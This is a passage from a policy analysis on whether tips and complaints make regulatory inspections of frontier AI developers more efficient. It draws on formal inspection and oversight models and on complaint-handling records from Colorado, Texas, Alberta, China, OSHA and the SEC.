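How much weaker depends on how often a false report would pass. Take a report with a 24% chance of being true, as in the earlier restaurant example, and suppose replication succeeds for 90% of true reports and 60% of false but plausible ones. A successful replication raises the chance to 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.456), or 32%. Suppose instead that an inspector checks a reliable log, which has a matching entry for 90% of true reports and 2% of false ones. Finding a matching entry raises the chance from 24% to 93%. These rates are invented, but they show why a regulator should not treat a successful replication as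 proof.

Replication also needs a detailed report of something an agent did, so it can't test a claim that managers ignored a warning or that too many employees could copy the weights. It is most useful for learning which hazard to look for before asking for records. With the access that Article 92 allows, the AI Office could run the same comparison on the developer's actual model, in the environment as it was on the day of the reported behavior, if the developer had kept both.

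## Does an unverified report make inspections more frequent or more costly?

A regulator has to spend time on each report it receives, even if the report turns out to be false. Whether that time is well spent depends on how many inspections follow, how much staff time each one takes, and the total effort, including triage (the first, quick sorting of reports). If *R* reports take *t* staff-days each to sort, and *N* inspections take *c* staff-days each, total effort is *Rt* + *Nc*. Every report the regulator reads adds to *Rt*, but reports can raise or lower either *N* or *c*.

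The evidence here comes from formal models. The worked examples use invented numbers, so they illustrate the reasoning and don't estimate anything about real developers.

### Patrols and alarms

In political science, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, drew the classic distinction between two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list its methods as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings, and describe this kind of oversight as centralised, active, direct and costly. In a fire-alarm system, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies, and waits to hear from them about problems. Programmed inspections are patrols in this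 sense, and report-triggered inspections are responses to alarms.

According to *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021), McCubbins and Schwartz argued that it is more efficient for Congress to rely on "fire alarms", or complaints from private parties. Those parties bear the cost of finding the problem, and an agency that expects complaints may behave better. Congress may therefore be supervising its agencies quite well even when it seems to neglect oversight.

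The argument depends on alarms requiring little effort from whoever receives them. Cameron and Gordon define a fire alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that requires little or no effort from the recipient. In their analysis of voters and politicians, an election challenger's alarm can be very informative, but only if voters can verify it with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can call it fake, and voters will often ignore it. An unverified report about a frontier developer falls far short of this condition, since checking it may take 200 staff-days.

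Lupia and McCubbins (1994) returned to patrols and alarms in *Learning from Oversight* because scholars still disagreed about whether delegating decisions to experts means giving up control of those decisions. In their model, the amount of usable information Congress gets depends partly on how hard it is to sound an alarm, which Congress decides when it writes the law. Legislatures make the same choice for AI when they decide who may report, what they may report about, and how much evidence they must provide.

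### Paying to learn the truth

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers two people who want to share a risk. One has an uncertain income that only she can see, but she can prove it to the other at a cost. Before either knows the income, they agree on when she must prove it and how much she will pay the other person.

When the person paying offers no proof of her income, her payment has to be a fixed sum. If it varied with her unproven income, she would always claim the income with the lowest payment. When she does offer proof, her payment plus the cost of proving it must come to less than the fixed sum, or she would pay the fixed sum instead. Townsend shows that under certain assumptions the best contract requires proof only when income falls below some level. This resembles ordinary debt, in which a company pays a fixed amount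 and opens its books only when it can't pay. The range of incomes that get checked depends on the cost of checking. In one of his examples, the range shrinks from every income to none as the cost rises from zero to the full payment being claimed.

Townsend then shows that checking at random can do better than checking every report of a bad year. Suppose a firm earns 50 and owes 30 in a bad year, earns 100 and owes 60 in a good year, and pays 10 for a check. After a good year, an honest firm keeps 40. If it falsely reports a bad year, it keeps 70 if nobody checks and loses everything if somebody does. A firm that cares only about its average income will be honest if the chance of a check is at least 3/7, or about 43%, so checking every report of a bad year would waste more than half of the checks. He notes that the timing of government bank audits is somewhat random, and that the US tax authority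 is said to choose some of its audits by chance.

In Townsend's contract, a firm that stays silent pays the full fixed sum, and it must submit to a check to pay less. An AI regulator that inspects only after reports does nearly the opposite, since a developer that reports no incident gets the lightest treatment and one that reports an incident invites an inspection. By Townsend's logic, the claims that most need occasional checks are those that benefit the party making them, and here the most beneficial claim is that nothing happened.

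The cost of checking can also affect how strict the underlying rule should be. Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, models a regulator that charges firms for risky differences in their activities and can learn about those differences through monitoring, certification, or reports backed by random audits. Even when certification and truthful reports reveal the same facts, costly audits justify a higher charge, because the regulator must spend more on audits to keep firms truthful when the differences are larger. The model does not concern AI, but a similar argument would favour stricter limits on activities whose safety is expensive to check, such as letting agents run unsupervised on internal systems.

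### When a report should lead to an inspection

Townsend's checks respond to a claim by the party that knows the truth. An outsider who sends a tip may be wrong, so the regulator has to decide how much to rely on the tip.

As before, an inspection costs *c* and averts a loss *L* if there is a violation. If the probability of a violation is *P*, an inspection averts an average loss of *PL*, so it is worthwhile when *P* exceeds *c*/*L*. For now, we assume that inspections find every violation and that developers do not react to the regulator's policy.

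If the violation rate is 10%, 100 out of 1,000 cases are violations. With the hit rate of 60% and the false-alarm rate of 10% from the restaurant example, 60 of those violations produce reports, and the other 900 cases produce 90 false alarms. A report therefore raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 60/150, or 40%. The absence of a report lowers it to 40/850, or 4.7%.

| *c*/*L* | Cases inspected without reports | Cases inspected with reports | Violations missed per 1,000 cases, without and with reports |
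|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | All | All | 0 and 0 |
| 0.08 | All | 15% | 0 and 40 |
| 0.2 | None | 15% | 100 and 40 |
| 0.5 | None | None | 100 and 100 |

When *c*/*L* is 20%, the 10% violation rate is too low to justify any inspection without a report, so reports raise inspections from none to 15% of cases. When *c*/*L* is 8%, the regulator would otherwise inspect everyone, and reports cut inspections to the same 15% because the absence of a report makes a violation unlikely enough to skip the inspection. Reports make no difference if *c*/*L* is below 4.7% or above 40%.

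The regulator is better off in both of the middle rows. If *L* is 100, its average cost per case, counting inspections and missed violations, falls from 10 to 7 when *c*/*L* is 0.2 and from 8 to 5.2 when it is 0.08. But in the second case it saves money by accepting 40 missed violations per 1,000 cases, up from none. That may be sensible for late paperwork. For stolen weights or a model that helps someone build a weapon, the loss is so large that *c*/*L* should be close to zero, so under the rule the regulator inspects every case, with or without a report.

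### When sorting reports uses up the budget

No AI regulator can inspect every case. With a fixed budget, the regulator can only rank cases by their probability of violation and inspect the likeliest first, and the time it spends ranking them reduces the number it can inspect.

The regulator in the earlier example has 1,000 staff-days a year, enough for five inspections of 200 days each. Without reports, it chooses five cases at random and finds an average of 0.5 violations (5 × 0.1). Suppose 100 reports arrive and each takes four days to sort. Sorting them takes 400 days, which leaves time for three inspections. If the regulator spends all three on reported cases, it finds an average of 1.2 violations (3 × 0.4).

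So the regulator carries out fewer inspections, and each takes the same effort as before. Total effort is still 1,000 days, but the regulator finds more than twice as many violations. Finding one violation now takes about 830 staff-days, including triage, down from 2,000. The loss of two inspections to paperwork is displacement, and in this example it is worth accepting.

The advantage shrinks as more reports arrive. With 150 reports, there is time for two inspections, which find 0.8 violations on average. At about 188 reports, triage takes 750 days, and inspections in the remaining 250 days find 0.5 violations, the same as with no reports. (If the regulator can only do whole inspections, it finds fewer violations than it would with no reports once there are more than 150.) At 250 reports, triage takes the whole budget. More generally, reports stop helping when triage takes a share of the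 budget equal to 1 minus the ratio of the two probabilities, which here is 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 75%.

These figures assume that every report concerns a different case, that extra reports are as accurate as the first ones, and that triage takes four days whatever the report contains. They also assume that the regulator learns nothing from triage about whether a report is true. It could therefore read four reports, inspect all four cases and find an average of 1.6 violations, with 184 days to spare. Reading the other 96 would leave time for one fewer inspection and bring no benefit in this simple version.

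A real regulator may still need to read everything, because one of the 96 could describe an attack in progress. The law may also require this, as it does for developers' incident reports in California.

Triage is worth much more if it can separate true reports from false ones. If 80% of true reports and 20% of false ones pass triage, 73% of those that pass are true, and three inspections find about 2.2 violations. The breakeven point then rises from 188 reports to about 216. It doesn't rise further because, with so many reports, the main problem is the time spent reading them, which more accurate sorting does not reduce.

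A second report about the same case can also take up the regulator's time without adding evidence. If the two reports are independent, together they raise the probability of a violation to 80%, since each multiplies the odds by six. But if the second sender merely read about the first sender's claim, the probability stays at 40% and the regulator has spent another four days. A widely covered incident is likely to produce many reports that only repeat an earlier claim.

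The regulator may also want to keep one of its three inspections for a developer that nobody has reported. With two inspections of reported cases and one of an unreported one, it finds about 0.85 violations on average instead of 1.2. That is a substantial reduction, but without such visits the regulator could not estimate the hit rate.

### When a report changes the cost of an inspection

So far each inspection has taken 200 days, whatever prompted it. A specific report can shorten an inspection, as the earlier tip about monitoring during one training run in March would. If such tips cut the average inspection to 120 days, the 600 days left after triage would again be enough for five inspections, which would find two violations on average. Shorter inspections also lower *c*/*L*, so the regulator should be willing to act on weaker reports.

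However, some of the saving comes from inspecting less. An inspector who checks only the March logs will miss a problem in April's, and a programmed inspection of the whole company might have found violations that no tip mentioned. A comparison of costs should therefore cover the same set of safety claims, or at least record how many claims each inspection examined.

Other reports make inspections take longer. Inspectors may have to hide which employee spoke to them, perhaps by requesting records they don't need, and a developer that knows it faces an accusation may contest every step. Vague allegations take especially long to reject, because showing that nobody at a company ignored a warning takes longer than finding one ignored warning. In the example, reports remain worthwhile until the average report-triggered inspection takes 480 days. At that point, inspectors could complete 1.25 inspections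 in 600 days and would find 0.5 violations on average. The limit is that high because reported cases are four times as likely to involve a violation, and it would be much lower if reports were less accurate.

### How developers respond

A developer that expects reports to lead to inspections has less to gain from a violation, so the violation rate should fall. In the basic inspection game, without reports, the regulator inspected 30% of the time (*b*/*F*, the gain from a violation divided by the penalty) and developers violated 20% of the time (*c*/*L*).

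Suppose reports arrive with the same hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate as above, and the regulator sees whether there is a report before deciding whether to inspect. If it inspects a share *r* of reported cases and no others, a developer that violates is caught with probability *hr*. The developer is then indifferent between violating and complying when *hrF* = *b*. With *b*/*F* at 0.3 and *h* at 0.6, the regulator inspects half of the reported cases.

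For the regulator to be willing to inspect some reported cases and leave others, 20% of them must involve a violation, which is the value of *c*/*L*. If developers violate at rate *v*, that condition is

0.6*v* / (0.6*v* + 0.1(1 − *v*)) = 0.2,

which gives *v* = 4%. Reports then arrive in 12% of cases (2.4% true and 9.6% false), and the regulator inspects half of them, or 6% of all cases. Violations have fallen from 20% to 4% and inspections from 30% to 6%.

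The odds of a violation are multiplied by the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the hit rate, here one-sixth. Without reports, a visit was worth its cost only if at least 20% of all developers were violating the rules. With reports, it is worth its cost if at least 20% of *reported* developers are, which happens when far fewer developers violate overall. The regulator therefore starts inspecting at a lower overall violation rate, and developers anticipate this.

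This reverses the result from the decision rule. With a fixed 10% violation rate and the same *c*/*L* of 0.2, reports raised inspections from none to 15% of cases. When developers adjust their behavior, reports cut inspections to a fifth of their former level. A regulator whose inspections decline after it opens a tip line can't tell from the decline alone whether developers are behaving better or reading tips has left its staff too little time to inspect.

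| Case | Violation rate | Inspection rate | Regulator's cost per developer, without triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 20% | 30% | 20 |
| Hit rate 60%, false-alarm rate 10% | 4% | 6% | 4 |
| Hit rate 60%, false-alarm rate 30% | 11% | 17% | 11 |
| Hit rate 20%, false-alarm rate 10% | 22% | 23% | 20 |

Triage barely changes the second row. If four staff-days cost a fiftieth as much as a 200-day inspection, triage adds about 0.05 to the regulator's cost of 4. It becomes expensive mainly when many people report the same case or when most reports are unrelated to frontier AI, and the game includes neither situation.

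In this game, a higher false-alarm rate adds triage costs and also makes each report weaker evidence of a violation. At a rate of 30%, developers can therefore violate more often before the regulator finds it worthwhile to respond.

If the regulator can commit to inspecting slightly more than half of reported cases, every developer complies, and the regulator's cost falls to about 1 per developer, compared with 6 for commitment without reports. But any reports it still received would be false alarms, and it would have to keep inspecting slightly more than half of them. That may be even harder to justify to a finance ministry than random visits that find nothing, because each inspection would look like the result of a bad tip.

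### Violations that nobody reports

If the hit rate is below *b*/*F*, here 0.3, inspecting every reported case is not enough to deter violations. In the last row of the table, where the hit rate is 20%, a developer gains 30 from a violation and expects to lose only 20, even with every reported case inspected.

In equilibrium, the regulator then has to inspect one in eight unreported cases as well as every reported one, which raises a violator's chance of being caught to 30%. Violations are slightly less likely in unreported cases, so the regulator is willing to inspect those cases only if violations are a little more common overall than before, and the violation rate rises from 20% to 22%. The regulator carries out fewer inspections and misses more violations than it would without reports, and its total cost is the same. Adding the cost of triage leaves it worse off.

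A regulator that inspected only after alarms would do far worse. If it didn't visit silent cases, either because it had no staff left or because the tip line seemed to be working, every developer in this example would profit from violating. The required hit rate is also higher if inspections are imperfect. When inspections find only half of violations, a violator is no worse off than a compliant developer even at a hit rate of 60%.

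A higher fine lowers the violation rate here, although it had no effect on it in the basic game. If the fine doubles to 200, the required hit rate drops from 30% to 15%, so reports with a hit rate of 20% become enough to deter. The violation rate falls from 22% to 11%.

An average hit rate can be misleading because a developer can choose which rules to break. Customers will probably notice if a model starts answering questions about explosives, but few people outside a small team will notice if internal monitoring lapses, so a developer can save money on monitoring just as it could if inspectors never looked. Reports and programmed inspections are therefore complements, and programmed inspections should go mainly to the parts of a company where reports are unlikely. These calculations all assume that people report at fixed rates, whatever they stand to gain or lose.

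### Regulators that gain nothing from checking

Some recent models cover the wider system in which users, regulators and the media all respond to one another. They use evolutionary game theory, in which people copy others in their own group who earn more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) begins with three groups. Users decide whether to adopt an AI product, developers decide whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay for effective checks. Regulators receive funding whenever users adopt the product, and this funding might represent taxes on sales.

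In this basic version, a regulator never gains from checking. It receives the same funding either way, and if it does check it has to pay for the checks and for any punishment. Harsher penalties for developers don't change that. Alalawi and colleagues then add a reward for each unsafe developer caught. With *x* as the share of users who adopt and *y* as the share of developers who are safe, the regulator's gain from checking becomes

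*x*(1 − *y*)(reward − cost of punishing) − cost of checking.

This can be positive while there are enough unsafe developers, but if all of them are safe, *y* is 1 and the regulator loses by checking, as in the inspection game. Their other remedy is for users to adopt a product only when they know that the regulator does its job. The regulator then loses its funding if it becomes lax, so it has a reason to check even when every developer is safe. This leaves open how users would find out whether the regulator is doing its job.

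### Adding the media

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, answer that question by adding a fourth group, commentators such as journalists, who recommend for or against adopting a product. A commentator can either guess or pay to investigate, which guarantees a correct recommendation. The commentator's reputation improves with correct recommendations and suffers from wrong ones. Users either follow the recommendations or never adopt the product.

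Investigation pays for the commentator if

*y* × *p* × (*B* + *D*) > *C*,

where *y* is now the share of users who follow recommendations, *p* is the chance that a guess is wrong, *B* is the reputational benefit of being right, *D* is the damage from being wrong and *C* is the cost of investigating. If every user follows recommendations, a guess is wrong half the time, *B* is 5 and *D* is 1, the left side is 3. Commentators will then investigate at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5. (One passage describes *p* as the chance of a *correct* guess, contrary to the payoff tables, but in the simulations it is 0.5, so the discrepancy does not affect them.)

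In one example that Balabanova and colleagues simulate, adoption is worth 4 to the developer, safety costs 0.5 and the regulator's penalty is 1.5. When commentators investigate developers, a safe product earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing, because users avoid it. When commentators guess and the regulator doesn't check, a safe product earns 1.5 and an unsafe one earns 2. If the regulator does check, the unsafe product earns only 1.25. Either commentators who investigate or a regulator that checks is therefore enough to make safety the better choice.

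In this model, if all press commentators investigate developers, regulators stop inspecting because they have nothing left to gain from it. The stable outcome is that developers are safe, users trust them and regulators do nothing. If commentators investigate regulators instead, inspections can continue and effective regulation can be stable, provided that investigations and checks are both cheap enough and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. The finding that inspections stop is somewhat doubtful, because it depends on users abandoning a product as soon as they read that it is unsafe.

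Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles for a single round. The simulated regulators never checked when commentators investigated developers, as the theory predicts, but they also usually did not check when commentators investigated regulators, which it does not predict. These results are weak evidence about real regulators, since each model only chose between two neutrally labelled options after reading a list of payoffs, and had no history or institution behind it.

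### When the press is the only check

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with no regulator. Users either adopt a developer's AI every time, never adopt it, follow free media that guess at random, or pay for good media that judge correctly with probability *q* whether the developer is safe. A developer gains *g* when a user adopts its AI, and making the AI safe costs it *s*.

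If all users follow good media, a safe developer earns *qg* − *s* on average and an unsafe one earns (1 − *q*)*g*. A developer therefore earns more by being safe only if (2*q* − 1)*g* exceeds *s*. In terms of reports, *q* is the hit rate and 1 − *q* is the false-alarm rate, so deterrence depends on the difference between them. A safe developer loses its customers after a false alarm, which reduces its reward for being safe. In the inspection game, by contrast, an inspection clears an innocent developer before anyone punishes it, so false alarms take up the regulator's time but do not directly reduce the developer's reason to comply. This is a good argument for paying to verify reports before acting on them, and it becomes stronger as reports become less accurate.

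The simulations end either in lasting cycles or in collapse. In the cycles, users stop paying for good media when most developers are safe and adopt every product, which lets unsafe developers back in and makes good media valuable again. One example sets *q* at 0.9, the gain from a safe product at 0.4, the loss from an unsafe one at 0.8 and the price of good media at 0.05. With these values, users do best to pay for information only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Below that range they do better to avoid AI products, and above it to trust every developer.

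Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran their main model from more than a million starting points, and 38.6% of the runs ended with no safe developers and no adoption. Simulations with small populations could escape this state because some players occasionally tried something new. With *g* at 0.4, cooperation broke down when good media cost users more than about 0.35 or safety cost developers more than about 0.25.

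They acknowledge that real users hear from many outlets, some of them biased, and that government enforcement is also needed. Their model also covers only harm to the person using the product. That is a serious limitation for frontier AI, since Hugging Face was not attacked by a product it had chosen to adopt, and the hacking of someone else's servers gave OpenAI's customers no direct reason to leave. The assumption that participants copy the more successful members of a large population also poorly fits an industry with about ten leading developers and one main regulator in each jurisdiction. The models are most useful for showing that even accurate reports can weaken a regulator's incentive to inspect, which a count of reports or violations would not reveal.

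## What happened to inspections in other industries when complaints came in?

The models do not specify how often a report leads inspectors to a real violation or how many programmed inspections it displaces. Regulators of oil wells, factories and workplaces have handled complaints for decades, and researchers have estimated both quantities from the regulators' records. All the measured evidence below comes from industries other than AI.

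### Oil and gas wells in Colorado

A 2013 report by the campaign group WORC, *Law and Order in the Oil and Gas Fields 2013*, put the average gap between inspections of Colorado's oil and gas wells at 3.9 years. An inspector responding to a nearby resident's complaint can therefore visit a well years before its next regular inspection.

*Private monitoring and public enforcement* (Maniloff and Kaffine, 2021) used records of the state's regulatory activity to compare complaint inspections with scheduled ones. Inspectors made two fewer scheduled inspections on days when they followed up a complaint. The paper found no evidence of a loss over a month or longer, so inspectors apparently caught up. However, some lasting loss could have gone undetected, because two missed visits are much harder to detect in a month's work than in a day's, when weather, travel and sick leave also change the monthly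 total.

Complaint inspections were at least as likely as scheduled ones to be followed by regulatory action. An earlier version of the study, *If you see (or smell) something, say something* (Maniloff and Kaffine, 2020), described them as "just as likely". If the two kinds of visit are equally productive, an inspector who replaces two regular inspections with one complaint inspection gets less done that day. The swap is worthwhile only if the inspector makes up the lost visits later, so the finding about the longer period matters more than the single-day finding.

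The Denver Post found a larger difference when it analysed about 43,000 Colorado inspections from 2000 to 2005. *Inspections lagging amid oil, gas boom* reports that wells failed 13% of inspections overall but 40% of those prompted by complaints. This finding and the previous one can both be right, because failing an inspection is a different outcome from regulatory action, and the newspaper seems to have compared raw rates without allowing for differences between wells.

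People were good at noticing nuisances such as noise and smell, but worse at identifying technical violations. After a complaint, inspectors did not increase inspections of the same company's other wells. That is reasonable if the cause was a faulty valve at one site, but it wastes information if the cause was a company-wide decision to spend less on maintenance.

### Factories and landfills in Texas

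The largest study, *Environmental citizen complaints* (Colmer, Evans and Shimshack, 2023), examined more than 130,000 complaints to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental regulator. It linked complaints from 2003 to 2019 with records of investigations and violations at over 23,000 facilities covered by two programmes under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution.

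In an ordinary month, the regulator investigated fewer than 3% of facilities. In the two months after a complaint, a facility's chance of being investigated rose by nearly 75 percentage points, according to the researchers' own summary, *Citizen complaints can be a useful early warning system for governments* (2023). Investigations associated with complaints were two to four times as likely as others to uncover violations, and the violations were more severe on average. The researchers found no sign that the regulator's response depended on race or income.

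Adrian Shelley of the campaign group Public Citizen quoted further figures from the study in testimony to Texas legislators (Shelley (2023), in *CSSB 471*). In the first month after a complaint, the chance of an investigation rose by 51%, of a formal warning by 6% and of an enforcement notice by 1%. These must be percentage points, because the study calls the last two effects very large against monthly averages of 0.32% and 0.048%. On that reading, the regulator opened between eight and nine extra investigations for each extra warning it issued that month. The extra investigations' true yield of warnings and enforcement notices is higher, because both stayed more frequent for up to four months.

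Colmer and colleagues conclude that investigating complaints is more cost-effective for the regulator, provided that the two kinds of investigation cost about the same. The earlier triage formula gives the share of the budget that sorting complaints can take up before the regulator would do better to ignore them. That share is half if complaint investigations are twice as likely to find a violation, and three-quarters if they are four times as likely. If they are only equally likely, as the Colorado study's lower bound allows, any time spent sorting reduces the number of violations found.

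Counting violations also undervalues routine investigations, because a visit that finds none may still have kept the facility in compliance.

It is less clear whether Texan complaints displaced other inspections. *Citizen complaints, regulator behavior, and air pollution emissions*, an early draft by two of the three researchers, Evans and Shimshack, used more than 50,000 complaints from 2003 to 2013. Its most refined method relied on wind and rain, which affect whether people complain but plausibly have no direct effect on the regulator or the factory. Complaints increased inspections and warnings at the facility concerned, but appeared to reduce both at other facilities. The extra inspections probably explain a slight improvement at the reported facilities, but overall compliance in the county did not change. The draft is marked "preliminary and seriously incomplete", and the abstract of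 the 2023 paper does not mention displacement, so the result justifies looking for displacement but does not prove it.

The regulator received 10,070 complaints in fiscal 2022. By Shelley's count, fewer than 5% of the more than 100,000 investigations it conducted each year came from complaints, so they could not have displaced many other investigations.

The regulator responds to complaints slowly. In fiscal 2025 it received 9,200 complaints, according to Public Citizen. It responded to 3% within a day, took at least 30 days to investigate 54%, and closed 30% without an investigation. Complaints had fallen since 2022, so their number cannot explain the delays. The regulator also made 3,600 fewer on-site investigations than in 2024, which suggests a shortage of capacity.

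A delayed inspection can make a true complaint look false. Shelley described a landfill whose neighbours complained about smells at night. Inspectors came during the day and smelled nothing, and this happened hundreds of times.

### Alberta's less useful complaints

Results from Canada are much less favourable. Eckert's *Public Complaints and Alberta's Environmental Regulation* covers environmental reports in the province from January 1996 to September 2002. Most public complaints were about odours. Officials investigated complaints less often over time, and complaints very rarely led to enforcement. Eckert's explanation is that complaints are cheaper than inspections but inaccurate, because the public lacks the information to assess environmental threats.

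Eckert's results differ from the Texas results partly because Eckert followed complaints through to enforcement, while the Texas comparison starts with investigations that had already begun. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 complaints, investigates 200 and takes action on 40. Its success rate is 20% per investigation but 4% per complaint. The regulator needs the first figure to decide whether to open an inspection and the second to decide how many people should read incoming complaints.

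Investigations may have fallen because officials learned that odour complaints seldom uncovered violations, which would mean the regulator was sorting complaints better. Another possible cause is that officials had less time, in which case the regulator was missing violations it would once have investigated.

The campaign group Earthworks also reports a low response rate in Colorado, where it says state regulators acted to reduce pollution in response to 14% of public complaints. Its members made 300 visits to 200 wells, compressor stations and processing plants to film pollution, and filed 66 complaints. The figure is one side's account, because Earthworks did the counting itself and campaigns against this kind of pollution.

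### A randomised test in China

In all of these studies, facilities that attract complaints may differ from those that do not. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which polluters would receive complaints. China publishes hourly emissions data for 24,620 major plants. Over eight months, the researchers assigned plants to groups, and when a plant in a complaint group broke its emissions limit, volunteers complained either privately or on the social network Weibo. They intervened in nearly 3,000 violations.

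Public complaints reduced plants' later violations by more than 60% relative to the control group. Private complaints with essentially the same wording had only a modest effect. The researchers also added ten likes and shares to some of the Weibo posts, which would otherwise have received fewer than one on average. Those posts were nearly 65% more likely to lead to an on-site investigation.

The violations were already in the official data, so the regulator could have looked up everything in the complaints. Public pressure, rather than new information, therefore changed how hard officials worked. The same pressure might make a regulator pursue a false but popular report about an AI company, although the experiment did not test false reports.

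The design also allowed a test of whether complaints about some plants drew officials' attention away from others. In 60% of the cities, 95% of plants were eligible for complaints, and in the rest, 70% were. If attention had shifted, plants in the control group should have polluted more in the cities with more complaints, but their violations stayed the same or fell. This is the best evidence that complaints need not cause harm elsewhere, but it comes from a working paper, and it measures what companies did, not how many inspections they received. A plant may have behaved better because its managers expected more scrutiny, even if no inspector came.

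### What happened when OSHA inspected almost everything

Workplace safety is a closer comparison with AI because employees can see more than neighbours can. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners have about 1,850 inspectors for more than 8 million worksites, according to OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*.

In September 1974 OSHA received a complaint about kepone, a toxic substance, at a pesticide plant in Virginia. It did not investigate until August 1975, after a state official had described serious illnesses among the workers. The case led to congressional hearings, and OSHA began inspecting in response to virtually every complaint.

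The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *How Effective Are OSHA's Complaint Procedures?* (1979). After the change, complaints rose from 6% to 16% of the workload, depending on the region, to between 21% and 56%, and to about 75% in some local offices. OSHA's complaint inspections more than doubled in a year, from 9,150 in fiscal 1976 to 19,300 in fiscal 1977, and by 1978 they outnumbered programmed inspections. The Pittsburgh office had stopped making programmed health inspections, and the Philadelphia office made only urgent ones, such as special investigations of grain elevators.

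In 80% of the complaints that GAO reviewed, OSHA inspectors found no violation related to the complaint. GAO reviewed selected files from eight offices, so this is not a national estimate. Inspectors cited serious hazards in 18% of OSHA's complaint inspections, but rarely the hazards that people had complained about. They often checked only the alleged problem, even where other serious hazards were likely.

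The policy was meant to prevent another kepone case, but it also delayed urgent cases because complaints about dangerous workplaces waited in the same queue as trivial ones. In October 1978, OSHA had a national backlog of 4,439 complaints. In Philadelphia, 89 of the 193 waiting complaints involved potentially serious hazards.

OSHA began screening complaints in September 1979. In the first four months of fiscal 1980, the share of inspections prompted by complaints fell by about eight percentage points, to roughly 27%, according to GAO's *The Effectiveness of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Complaint Procedures*. Since 1996 the agency has generally handled less serious complaints by phone and fax. It describes the alleged hazard to the employer, who must investigate and send back proof that the hazard is gone. Long-serving officials said this had eliminated the backlog,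 according to GAO's *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies* (2004).

In fiscal 2000 and 2001, OSHA inspectors found serious violations at half of the worksites they visited after complaints, up from 18% in the late 1970s. Better screening of complaints is a likely reason, though other changes in enforcement over those two decades may have contributed. The rate was about the same at worksites that OSHA had targeted for their high injury rates, so screened complaints were about as good a guide to serious violations as injury rates were.

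The screening still depended on what people told the agency. Officials told GAO that some complainants overstated hazards because they lacked expertise, and that some former employees and competitors misrepresented hazards on purpose. GAO wanted OSHA to collect better information at the start, but the Labor Department worried that more demands would discourage employees from reporting.

OSHA's figures for 2019 to 2024 and its summary for 2025 show how the balance has changed since then. Unprogrammed inspections include those that follow accidents and referrals, as well as complaints.

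| Fiscal year | All inspections | Programmed | Unprogrammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 33,393 | 14,900 | 18,493 |
| 2020 | 21,710 | 8,729 | 12,981 |
| 2021 | 24,333 | 10,584 | 13,749 |
| 2022 | 31,820 | 14,081 | 17,739 |
| 2023 | 34,221 | 15,844 | 18,377 |
| 2024 | 34,625 | 17,170 | 17,455 |
| 2025 | 30,273 | 13,962 | 16,311 |

Complaints led to 7,509 inspections in 2024, or 22% of the total. Complaint and programmed inspections can rise together, as they did between 2022 and 2023, when complaint inspections increased by 1,432 and programmed inspections by 1,763. But when the total fell by 4,352 in 2025, programmed inspections accounted for 74% of the drop. In 2020, programmed inspections fell by 41% and unprogrammed ones by 30%. The pandemic and changes in priorities affected these numbers, but the pattern is what one would expect if an agency short of capacity keeps responding to reports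 and cuts programmed inspections, which no one has requested.

### Securities tips and very prolific senders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relies on tips from people with inside or specialist knowledge, because the public can't easily notice accounting fraud. Its whistleblower programme pays them 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million. In fiscal 2024, when it had about 5,000 staff, the agency reported receiving more than 24,000 whistleblower tips, including more than 14,000 from just two people.

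Without those two senders, the total was roughly 10,000. The headline figure would have badly misled anyone who used it to estimate how much fraud there was or how many investigators the agency needed. The extra work may have been modest, though. If each of the two senders' 14,000 tips took 15 minutes to read, reading them all would have taken 3,500 hours, or about a year's work for two people. A large agency can absorb that, but it would be a serious loss to an office of 71 people.

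The share of tips that lead to cases is harder to establish. The SEC brought 431 stand-alone enforcement actions in fiscal 2024. Even if each had started with a tip from a different whistleblower, those tips would make up under 2% of the year's total, or about 4% if tips from the two prolific senders are excluded. The true share is probably lower, since many cases start in other ways. These limits are rough because cases often take years and one tip can expose several companies.

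The SEC can permanently bar people from whistleblower awards after they submit three frivolous award applications. This discourages people who want money, but not people who send tips for other reasons.

Texas has gone further. In 2023 a state senator proposed fining people who made three or more complaints in a year that did not lead to enforcement. He cited, among others, a person who had filed 28 complaints about one landfill without a confirmed violation. Those 28 complaints are under 0.3% of a typical year's total in Texas, so the problem was far smaller than the SEC's. The law now in force, in the *Complaint File* section of the Texas Water Code, has no fine. It lets the regulator decline a complaint if there is no reasonable chance of substantiating it and either the sender has made at least five unsubstantiated complaints in seven years or the complaint repeats others about the same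 site from the past year.

A rule like this saves time but also screens out some true reports. The landfill's neighbours could have made five true complaints within a week and had them all recorded as unsubstantiated because inspectors kept arriving at the wrong time of day. For the same reason, an AI regulator should not count a report against its sender just because the developer's answer left the matter unresolved.

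### What carries over to AI

Colorado's reassuring result about displacement probably does not carry over to audits of AI developers. If a complaint displaces two regular visits in a day, an inspector must normally make at least two a day, or 40 in a month of 20 working days, and can easily fit in a lost visit later. The regulator in the earlier examples carries out five inspections a year, so 40 would take it eight years. One unplanned inspection uses a fifth of its annual budget, and it can catch up only by shortening or cancelling other inspections. OSHA's experience in the 1970s, when complaints displaced whole programmes of work, is a better guide to the risk.

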